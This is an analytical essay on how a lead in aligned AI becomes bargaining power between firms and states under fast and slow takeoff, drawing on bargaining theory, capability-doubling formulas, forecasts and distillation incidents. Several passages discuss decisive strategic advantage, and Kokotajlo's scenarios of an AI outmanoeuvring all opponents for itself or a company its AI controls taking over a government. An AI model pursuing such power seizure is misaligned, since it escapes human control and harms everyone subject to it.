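# Who gains from aligned AI: how a technical lead becomes bargaining power under fast and slow takeoff

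## What is divided, who claims it, and what a lead and a takeoff are

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. If researchers solve it, an advanced AI system will do what its operator wants, but who operates it and who benefits will still be open questions. A company could run such a system for its shareholders, and a government could run it for its citizens or for one ruler. The gains could be very large, and the parties who want a share of them have conflicting interests. Economics, bargaining theory and the study of international conflict are all relevant to how they would divide the gains. The division depends heavily on how far ahead the most advanced party is and how quickly AI improves.

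Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two problems that are often both called "alignment". An AI system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to other people. It has social alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarisation, and changes nothing. The system does what Mark wants, so it has direct alignment but not social alignment. Better engineering would not have helped, because the conflict was between Mark and everybody else. Korinek and Balwit look to laws, social norms and markets to mediate such conflicts. Below, "aligned AI" means AI with direct alignment, which reliably does what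 its operator intends.

### Who has a claim, and to what

The developers of frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) are the obvious claimants, since they own the systems and can charge for them. They depend on companies that make advanced chips and run cloud data centres, which can raise their prices or favour one developer over another. Both groups depend on their home governments, which can tax, regulate, buy from or take over the companies.

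The government's claim may be the stronger one in a contest. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) raised the possibility of a single AI project coming to dominate the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to that part of the book, thought others were much more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to start seizing theirs.

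Rival states with their own AI programmes can compete, copy, threaten or try to slow the leader down. States without frontier AI have less to bargain with. They can mainly offer access to their markets, energy and minerals, and diplomatic support. Citizens and workers can bargain with their votes, where they have them, and with their labour, which loses bargaining value as AI replaces it. Governments may not protect them in time. Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, warned that competition between the United States and China could push AI through the economy before either had a coherent policy on automation.

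These parties want different things. Profit goes to companies and their owners. Economic growth can raise incomes widely, but it may not. Both could leave everyone better off, and money can compensate those who lose. Military power is largely relative, so a state that gains it weakens its rivals, who may not accept money in exchange. AI might also open up new resources, such as energy and materials in space, and an early arriver could take most of them before others can compete.

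### Leads, diffusion and takeoff

The leader is the party with the most capable AI, whether a firm, a state or a bloc of states, and a follower is a party behind it. A lead can be measured in time, as the number of months until the follower reaches the leader's present level, or in capability, as the ratio or gap between the two at one moment. The same six-month lead can be a small capability gap when progress is slow and a large one when it is fast.

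Capability at the frontier is also only part of what matters economically. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, tracked the gaps between a leading and a following bloc in how good their AI is, how widely they have deployed it, and how much hardware they have to run it. A country with slightly worse models but far more data centres could still be ahead economically.

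Diffusion works against every lead. It is the spread of the leader's technology to others through publication, sales, copying, staff moves or theft. Past technological leads have tended to erode this way, and part of the disagreement about AI is over whether an AI lead would too.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes weeks or months, and a slow one takes years, with large effects along the way. One route to a fast takeoff is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates without needing more chips.

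*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives a more precise test than "large effects along the way". It calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. If the intervals could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because an economy that doubles in one year has also doubled over any four years containing it. At 3% annual growth, world output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, which is far outside modern experience. So even a "slow" takeoff is extremely quick by ordinary standards, and the AI that precedes the most powerful systems has a larger effect on the world, sooner, than it would in a fast one.

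Christiano expected a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, and a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as much impact. The main counterexample is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains only about three times smaller than ours and have achieved almost nothing technologically. Christiano's answer was that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technological ability, whereas developers will be optimising AI for usefulness at every stage. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky did not accept this. In a 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about whether nearly complete technologies usually have nearly complete effects. Yudkowsky thought they often do not, and expected regulation and slow adoption to hold back the economic impact of weaker AI, so that output would stay on trend until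 something abrupt happened. (Yudkowsky expects the abrupt thing to be a catastrophe, but the point about output does not depend on that.)

The test can also classify smooth progress in AI as a fast takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* illustrates this by splitting the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. Suppose the AI part starts very small and grows at a constant rate, with no sudden breakthroughs, while the rest grows at 3% a year. If the AI part quadruples every year, total output rises by only about two-thirds in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as fast. If it triples every year, output more than doubles over those four years, so the takeoff counts as slow.

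For the division of gains, a more serious objection is that power can shift before output changes, as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. AI capabilities speed up growth only after a lag, because firms need time to adopt new technology. A decisive shift in power may come from different capabilities and after a different lag, so there is no particular reason for the two to happen together.

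Kokotajlo's historical case is European expansion. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans, even though world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity. Strong growth began only around 1850. Kokotajlo also described a future version in which a government requisitions a country's largest computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is too expensive to transform the economy, but it may still be good enough to outmanoeuvre every opponent. In Kokotajlo's story the AI does this for itself, but an obedient one could do it for the government.

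Christiano disagreed, replying that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, leaving time to deploy them widely before substantially better ones arrived. He may be right about timing, but a reason to expect output and power to move together doesn't make output a measure of power. His test is better suited to the narrower purpose of telling whether large economic gains reach the world before the most dramatic changes do.

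One alternative is to measure the takeoff by what AI can do. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, who estimated about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The forecast is several years old, but its measure avoids Kokotajlo's objection because it does not depend on firms adopting AI.

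### What each side gets without a deal

Suppose a leader and a follower could both gain from an agreement, perhaps one that trades access to AI for access to markets, or that avoids an expensive race. Each party's disagreement payoff is what it gets if they fail to agree. The bargaining surplus is their total gain from a deal compared with no deal. A party with a good disagreement payoff can demand a larger share, because it loses less by refusing.

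The standard way to calculate the shares comes from the mathematician John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which starts from four conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet. No other available deal should be better for both sides. If the two sides are in symmetrical positions, they should gain equally. The settlement should stay the same if options they would not have chosen are removed, or if either side's satisfaction is measured in different units. The only settlement that meets all four conditions is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs.

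When the thing being divided is money, and each side values every extra unit equally, the rule becomes very simple. Each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus. With 100 to divide, and writing L and F for the leader's and follower's disagreement payoffs,

leader's share = L + ½(100 − L − F) = 50 + ½(L − F).

If both would get 10 without a deal, the surplus is 80 and each ends up with 50. If the leader would get 60 and the follower 10, the surplus is 30. Each gains 15, so the leader ends up with 75 and the follower with 25.

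| Situation | Leader without a deal | Follower without a deal | Surplus | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal positions | 10 | 10 | 80 | 50 / 50 |
| Leader does well alone | 60 | 10 | 30 | 75 / 25 |
| Follower suffers without a deal | 10 | −40 | 130 | 75 / 25 |

Only the difference between the two payoffs enters the formula, so the leader gains as much by making the follower 50 worse off as by making itself 50 better off. Harming the follower goes beyond Nash's original case, in which neither side can affect the other without consent. Nash's later work covered threats by having each side first choose what it would do if talks failed.

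The split also depends on the size of the total. Suppose AI raises the amount to be divided from 100 to 1,000 while the disagreement payoffs stay at 60 and 10. The leader then gets 525 and the follower 475, almost an even split. If the disagreement payoffs also grow tenfold, to 600 and 100, the split returns to 75% and 25%. So a lead in AI helps in bargaining only to the extent that it increases how much of the new wealth the leader could get without the follower's cooperation. If the leader could get 95 of the original 100 alone and the follower 10, these payoffs would add up to more than the total, so there would be no surplus to bargain over.

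Nash's conditions are one justification for an even split of the surplus, and the economist Ariel Rubinstein gave another in 1982 (Rasmusen 2020, *Back to Bargaining Basics*). In Rubinstein's model, two parties take turns making offers, and both lose from delay. If a unit received one round later is worth 0.9 of a unit now, the party that makes the first offer gets about 53% and the other about 47%, and the gap shrinks toward zero as both become more patient. However, experiments with real bargainers have not consistently supported any one formula, so the figures in the table are best read as illustrations.

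Patience also differs between parties. In *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, Muthoo (2000) thought that poor countries often get worse trade deals than rich ones partly because they need the agreement sooner. The same presumably applies to states without frontier AI.

Muthoo's account also limits the 75 to 25 result. A seller values a house at £50,000, a buyer values it at £70,000, and they would ordinarily settle on £60,000. A rival offer of £59,000 changes nothing, because the seller would not take it over the £60,000 already available. A rival offer of £65,000 raises the price only to £65,000, because the buyer just has to match it. Muthoo calls a rival offer like these an outside option, which a party can take only by ending the talks for good. An inside option is what a party receives while the talks continue, and even a modest one improves that party's position.

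So if the leader can collect its 60 only by walking away permanently, the follower has to offer just 60, and the split is 60 to 40. The split is 75 to 25 only if the leader is collecting while negotiations continue, or if there is a real risk that they will collapse for reasons neither side controls.

### How a lead changes the payoffs

A lead can improve the leader's disagreement payoff or worsen the follower's. The leader can sell AI services, which earns it income with or without a wider agreement, and it can withhold them from a follower that has come to rely on them.

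A lead can also grow. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asked whether the country leading in AI could become dominant through economic growth alone, without acting aggressively towards anyone. Sytsma, writing for RAND, calls the economic version of a runaway lead a decisive economic advantage (DEA), in which the lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Sytsma treats a DEA as the capacity to dominate, whether or not the leader intends to, and assumes throughout that the AI systems work reliably.

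The remaining way is force. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a military advantage comparable perhaps only to nuclear weapons. Bostrom calls the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), an advantage large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". A DSA could come from growth as well as weapons.

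Muthoo's distinction suggests that these routes would affect bargaining differently. Income from sales and growth keeps arriving while the parties negotiate. Starting a war is closer to leaving the talks for good, so threatening one should change the split only if the leader would rather fight than accept what the follower is already offering. Force short of war, such as a blockade, can hurt the follower for as long as the talks last, so it would influence the split more than a threat of war.

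The payoffs above are fixed, but they would change during a takeoff. A follower might accept 25 today yet doubt that the leader would keep providing it once much stronger. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because both know that one side will later be strong enough to break it. In the worst case it leads to preventive war, where one side attacks now because it expects to be weaker later.

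## How the speed of progress changes what a few months are worth

Suppose the follower develops AI along the same path as the leader, but L months later. The follower can then do today what the leader could do L months ago, so the ratio between their capabilities is the factor by which the leader has improved over the last L months. The length of the lead and the leader's rate of improvement over that time therefore determine the lead in capability.

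If capability doubles every T months, it doubles L/T times in L months, so

capability ratio = 2^(L/T).

| Capability doubles every | What a 6-month lead is worth | Lead needed to be 10 times as capable |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.2 times | 80 months |
| 6 months | 2 times | 20 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 3.3 months |

The formula applies only to capabilities that can meaningfully double, such as the amount of research an AI system can do per day on given hardware. If T and the six-month lead both stay the same, a leader that is twice as capable as the follower today will still be twice as capable in five years.

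If AI speeds up its own improvement, however, each doubling may take less time than the one before. The simplest curve of this kind is hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes half as long as the previous one, so capability would reach infinity at a finite date, t*. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Real growth would not get that far, because chips, power or ideas would run out first, but the curve may describe growth before that point reasonably well.

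On this curve, capability is inversely proportional to the time remaining until t*. If the leader has t* − t months to go, the follower has t* − t + L, so

capability ratio = (t* − t + L) / (t* − t).

| Time before t* | Time to the leader's next doubling | What a 6-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12 months | 1.25 times |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 2 weeks | 7 times |

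The ratio now climbs even though the lead stays at six months, but it climbs less than the leader's current speed might suggest. One month before t*, the leader is doubling its capability in two weeks, and putting T = ½ into the steady formula would give a ratio of about 4,000 instead of 7. The steady formula assumes that the leader has been going at that speed for the whole six months, when it spent most of them improving far more slowly. So a sudden burst of speed makes an existing lead enormously valuable only after the leader has spent some time at the new speed.

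A larger ratio also does not last longer. If progress levels off after t*, the follower reaches the same level six months after the leader. The leader has that long to turn a very large advantage into something that will last after the follower catches up, such as long contracts, a stock of hardware or control of territory.

### Whether two projects take off together

Bostrom compared the usual gap between competing projects with the length of a takeoff, and argued that a fast takeoff would probably produce a single dominant project. According to Grace's summary of the chapter, the leading project in past technology races was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Bostrom's fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, his moderate one months to years, and his slow one decades or centuries (*Superintelligence 6*, the guide to the preceding chapter). If the leader's takeoff lasts a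 week and the follower is six months behind, the leader finishes before the follower starts. Two projects would go through a fast takeoff together only if they happened to begin within days of each other, which is unlikely when gaps usually last months. In a takeoff lasting decades, the same gaps are comparatively small, and several projects would probably be in it at once.

Bostrom's fast takeoff is much shorter than the weeks or months that count as fast here. If a takeoff lasts eight months, a follower six months behind enters it before the leader has finished. Bostrom also argued that, in such cases, a close second can still end up far behind if progress accelerates. Under the hyperbolic formula, a leader one month ahead is about 1.2 times as capable as the follower when t* is six months away, and 5 times as capable when it is one week away.

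Bostrom expected progress to accelerate because AI would do more of the work of improving AI, and he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* set out this argument step by step and concluded that it did not hold. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to leave several powerful parties, because developers would license copies of their systems and competitors would have time to develop comparable ones.

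Christiano accepted, in the essay that defined slow takeoff, that a 12-month lead could be decisive even then, because so much would happen in each month. But the same speed would make the lead very hard to get. Christiano compared such a lead to one country having aircraft thirty years before anyone else. The leader would have to make a year's worth of extremely rapid progress that nobody else had made, while everyone else was also working at the new speed.

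In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, and that even this would give it only a modest fraction of total output. Under steady doubling, a 10,000-fold advantage requires a lead of about 13 doublings, which is roughly 13 months if capability doubles monthly but more than six and a half years if it doubles every six months. On the hyperbolic curve, a 6-month lead becomes a 10,000-fold advantage only in the last half-hour before t*, when the curve is no longer a meaningful model.

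One reader of the guide objected that a project might not have to outproduce the world, only overcome the relevant armed forces. Christiano replied that a 1,000-fold increase would still leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He did allow one other way for a small group to become dominant, if the value of what it already owns changed abruptly. If AI research capacity suddenly became the most important resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could find itself with 90%. He thought this unlikely, and it would have to take people by surprise, because otherwise they would presumably bid for the same resources, or take them, beforehand.

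### Kokotajlo's argument for a lead of months

Christiano's slogan at the time was that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted Christiano's expectations but disagreed about the result, arguing that there was still at least a 30% chance that a single project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

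Kokotajlo claimed that at several moments in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the whole world of thirty years earlier. He used the Elo ratings from chess, in which a player 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time, and guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points ahead of the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Kokotajlo said he is not a historian, and these are judgements rather than measurements. If they are right, a 30-year lead was enough to defeat the rest of the world in an industrial age, and the equivalent lead would be 3 years if progress were 10 times faster, or about four months if it were 100 times faster.

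Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness similarly suggests that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be worth as much as a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, which he illustrates with the 1991 Gulf War. He adds that a lead of only months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

Both conversions assume that every step in turning better technology into military strength speeds up equally. If AI makes research ten times faster but factories don't speed up, a three-year lead gives the leader thirty years' worth of better designs but only three years' worth of extra production.

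Kokotajlo used a simple model to explain how a project could get so far ahead. In it, each project can use all public innovations plus those it has kept to itself. Since everyone has the public ones, the project with the most private innovations is ahead of every other project, even if it produces only a small part of the world's innovations. This was his answer to the usual objection that, to get that far ahead, a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. And if having more innovations helps a project find new ones, the leader's private stock grows faster than anyone else's.

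A project's hoard of private technology shrinks when secrets leak or when the project sells products that others can copy. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and sales to speed up 10 to 100 times along with the technology, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same as before. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb. DeepMind was losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year at the time, with no profit in sight. A project with similar support could go without selling its best work for perhaps five years.

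In Kokotajlo's sketch, the leader starts a year ahead, and spying, sales and leaks reduce the lead to six months. He judged that six months would by then be like 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. Under the slogan, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so it would meet his 30-year standard only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as during the Industrial Revolution. He also considered whether other projects could band together and shut the leader out. He thought AI research was harder to pool than trade, because it depends on a small number of people working closely together, and a successful coalition would be another project that might gain a decisive strategic advantage.

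### The mistake, and what survives it

Within months, Kokotajlo found an error in his own argument that his critics had missed. He explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in clock time. A given number of ideas equals a fixed amount of time only while the pace of progress is constant. If the leader has 60 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains 10 ideas a month, the lead is six months. If the follower starts gaining 100 a month, the same 60 ideas give a lead of 18 days.

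Whether the lead in clock time shrinks like this depends on where projects get their ideas. If each project relies entirely on its own, the leader's advantage in ideas grows while its lead in clock time stays fixed. Kokotajlo compares the leader and follower to two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but they stay three seconds apart. The formulas at the start of the section describe this case.

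Now suppose that the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself, and the other 90% are public discoveries that everyone can use. This is like a strong wind pushing both cars and providing 90% of the front car's acceleration. The distance between the cars grows a little, but the time between them shrinks a lot, because the car behind now covers that distance much faster.

Suppose that doubling capability always takes the same number of ideas, and that the leader adds nothing to its hoard of ideas. The hoard is then worth a fixed number of doublings. When general progress speeds up, the doubling time T and the lead L shrink in the same proportion, so the leader's capability advantage, 2^(L/T), does not change. For example, a 6-month lead gives a 2x advantage when capability doubles every six months. If capability starts doubling every month, the lead shrinks to one month and the advantage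 stays at 2x, whereas a lead that remained at six months would give 64x.

Kokotajlo's own standard leads to the same conclusion. He thought a 30-year lead was necessary in ordinary times, so a 3-year lead is a tenth of what is needed. If progress speeds up tenfold, the necessary lead falls to 3 years, but the actual lead falls to about 0.3 years, which is still a tenth. He concluded that for a leader producing a small fraction of general progress, keeping a 3-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. This is very similar to Christiano's comparison with aircraft.

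After the correction, Kokotajlo still thought that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably give a DSA in a takeoff of that speed, and that leads of this size are reasonably common today. He no longer claimed that a project had a good chance of keeping such a lead for several years while everything accelerated.

He also made an exception for cases where one actor does much of the research. If a single corporation were doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough for a DSA. He gave no calculation, but the assumptions above allow a simple one. If the leader hoards everything it finds while everyone else publishes, a leader that finds 10% of new ideas has ten ideas for every nine its rival has. By the time the leader has doubled its capability ten times, the rival has doubled nine times, so the leader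 is twice as capable. If the leader finds 30%, the rival has doubled only seven times, and the leader is 8 times as capable. That may not be decisive, but the advantage rises steeply with the share of research the leader keeps to itself.

Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed partly about who might be the leader. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less time as progress accelerated, but he had doubts about smaller entities such as corporations. Kokotajlo replied that small groups have often gained control of large ones, and that he imagined a company taking over the United States government, through lobbying and activism aided by its technology, more than fighting it. He usually had in mind a company that its own AI already controlled. With aligned AI, the company's owners could attempt the same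 takeover.

A reader suggested another way to rescue the original argument. Leaking and spying are largely social activities, and if they speed up less than research does, a leader can hoard more ideas before a given secret gets out. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but could not say whether it would make up for the automatic shrinking of the lead.

### How fast progress is now

The most widely used measure of pace is the time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report by the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder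 tasks with checkable answers. At this pace, a six-month lead is 1.7 doublings, which makes the leader's time horizon about 3.2 times the follower's. If the leader's is 27 hours, the follower's is about eight and a half.

That does not make the leader 3.2 times as powerful. Some valuable work may need a 20-hour horizon, so the follower cannot do it, while other work needs only an hour and both can do it equally well. Power also depends on how many copies each side can run and what it connects them to. Progress on these tasks may also not carry over to others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR tested models' judgement by having them design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up after 2024, but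 cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

Data from inside the AI companies also give shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So in October the agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of around three hours, compared with 27 hours on METR's tasks. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

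Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures like these to argue that forecasts based on time horizons exaggerate both what AI can do and how fast it is improving. At a stricter success rate of 80%, the horizon on OpenAI's internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. Naam is right about what AI can do, but the success rates above do not show slower growth. In both March and October, doubling the length of a task lowered the agents' success rate by about ten percentage points. Over the seven months between, their success rate at a given length rose by 22 or 23 points. That is roughly two doublings in seven months, which is close to METR's pace, although the estimate rests on only four numbers.

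METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Faster growth in computing power was not the cause. METR saw no sign of an obstacle that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in this because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

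If a developer works at twice its former pace, it makes as much progress in six months as it used to make in twelve. In the steady formula this squares the ratio, so a 6-month lead that used to give a ratio of 1.5 now gives 2.25. With a speedup in METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the ratio would be between 1.7 and 3.4. These figures assume that the follower has sped up as well. If only the leader has, its lead also grows by a month every month, because it makes two months of the follower's progress in that time.

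There is little evidence that Anthropic is pulling away from its rivals in this way. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that METR's estimate of the speedup from benchmark scores was 1.9 times for Anthropic's own models and 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. To explain the difference, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Neither explanation would mean that Anthropic's rivals are falling behind.

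The source of the acceleration matters in Kokotajlo's car analogy. An AI developer that speeds up mainly by using its own models depends less on public discoveries, which should help it keep its lead in clock time. It may also keep what it learns private. Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other AI developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked showing others how to go faster, which would make the dangers worse. Whatever the motive, the withheld details are hoarded ideas in Kokotajlo's sense.

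Outsiders may also underestimate a lead because they cannot see the best models. Anthropic's documentation for Haiku 5.5 estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, counted three internal models in the data that were better than any the public had seen.

### Which curve progress is on

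None of this settles whether the steady formula or the hyperbolic one is the better guide. Cunningham and colleagues worked out that the choice depends on how much the rate of new algorithmic improvements rises when existing algorithms become 1% more efficient. Past discoveries make further ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps to find still better algorithms. If these two effects together raise the rate of improvement by more than 1%, progress accelerates even without additional researchers or chips. At exactly 1% it continues at a steady exponential rate, and below 1% it fizzles out unless developers keep adding people and computing power. The hyperbolic curve above corresponds to 2%.

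They then roughly estimated where things stand, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. For progress to accelerate by itself, a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated that the actual effect since the arrival of coding agents had been about 9%, and that it had been growing. On these numbers, progress still relies on developers adding more inputs, and the steady formula describes the present better than the hyperbolic one. They made the estimate in September 2026, before METR reported on Anthropic, and did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

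Such an acceleration need not continue until some t*. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a shortage of experimental computing power, data or human judgement could later weaken the feedback. The acceleration could also be limited to narrow skills, such as optimising AI software, without similar gains in the rest of the economy. A leader might then be many times better than the follower at improving AI but only a little better at most things people would pay for.

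Forecasters disagree widely about how fast AI will progress from here. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026. Every forecaster in the update expected that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slowed progress a great deal. Their estimates of the chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. If these forecasts are right, AI could go from the first level to the second in less than a year, and a follower six months behind might still be replacing its researchers when the leader had systems better than any human expert. A 6-month lead would then be worth far more than the 3.2 times implied by current time horizons, provided the lead did not shrink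 in the meantime.

The researcher Ege Erdil was much more sceptical in a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast later that month, where he gave 2040 as his median estimate for the full automation of work. Six months is about 4% of the time until then. A follower would have more than a decade to copy, overtake or buy from the leader, so a lead today would be weak evidence of who would be ahead at the end.

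Erdil nevertheless gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AI better than any human expert. Even a modest chance of such fast progress greatly raises the average ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's, because that ratio rises steeply with speed. Suppose capability has an 80% chance of doubling every two years and a 20% chance of doubling every month. A 6-month lead will most likely make the leader 1.2 times as capable as the follower, but the average over the two cases is about 14 times. This average doesn't measure what a lead is worth in bargaining, because being 14 times as capable does not bring 14 times the income or security. Still, a follower that thinks a fast takeoff unlikely could have good reason to give up a lot to avoid being six months behind, and the leader could have good reason to refuse the offer.

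## How leads leak away, and how large they are now

A six-month lead loses value if it shrinks, and a follower has several ways to shrink it. The leader can block most of them, but doing so usually reduces its sales or slows its research.

### Published results, and learning that something works

A follower can learn a great deal by reading. If the leader publishes a method that took a year of failed experiments to find, a competent reader may reproduce it in weeks. Published improvements also reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that training a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, takes 700 times less computing power in 2026 than it did in 2019, a halving roughly every nine months. At that rate, a follower that trains an equivalent model six months after the leader needs a little over 60% as much computing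 power, provided it has learned of the improvements.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article on the AI race, describes falling costs as perhaps the most important reason that leads erode. Its example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a model comparable to OpenAI's o1. Training cost $6 million, compared with roughly $100 million for American competitors, although the whole project probably cost far more.

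A leading company that stops publishing its research loses little as long as others keep publishing, because it can still read their papers. It may find recruiting harder, since many researchers want credit for their work. If every company stopped publishing, progress would probably slow for all of them.

Keeping methods secret does not hide results, though. A rival that sees a product do something new learns that the goal is reachable, and can drop other approaches that had looked equally promising. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. Four months later DeepSeek released its own, R1, which scored about 139 on the Epoch AI index, slightly above the 137 of OpenAI's o1-mini. The timing alone is not enough to tell how much DeepSeek gained from seeing that the goal was reachable, and how much from its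 own earlier work or from copying.

The leader could withhold the hint only by keeping the capability itself secret, which would rule out selling it openly. Restricting access is not enough. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos 5 to the public, as *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* noted, but its rivals still knew it existed.

### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but a rival can also do it without permission. The model's reasoning is the most valuable material because, as OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains, the intermediate steps can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

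Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of exchanging over 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This account is Anthropic's, and Moonshot has denied developing its models in this way.

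80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that Chinese models are about six and a half months behind American ones, though researchers would expect a gap of about 13 months based on computing power alone. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap, which is like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

The leader can close this channel completely only by refusing to sell access, but narrowing it costs much less. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported a false positive rate below 0.1%, so few honest customers should be affected. However, hiding a model's reasoning to protect it also makes its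 answers harder for customers to check.

A bigger difficulty is that a follower needs only one seller with weaker defences. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*, the two companies turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened access. The report relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has published technical evidence for it. OpenAI has since strengthened its protections. If the story is right, no American developer can protect the national lead alone, and each has some reason to leave that work to the others.

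### Open weights, staff and theft

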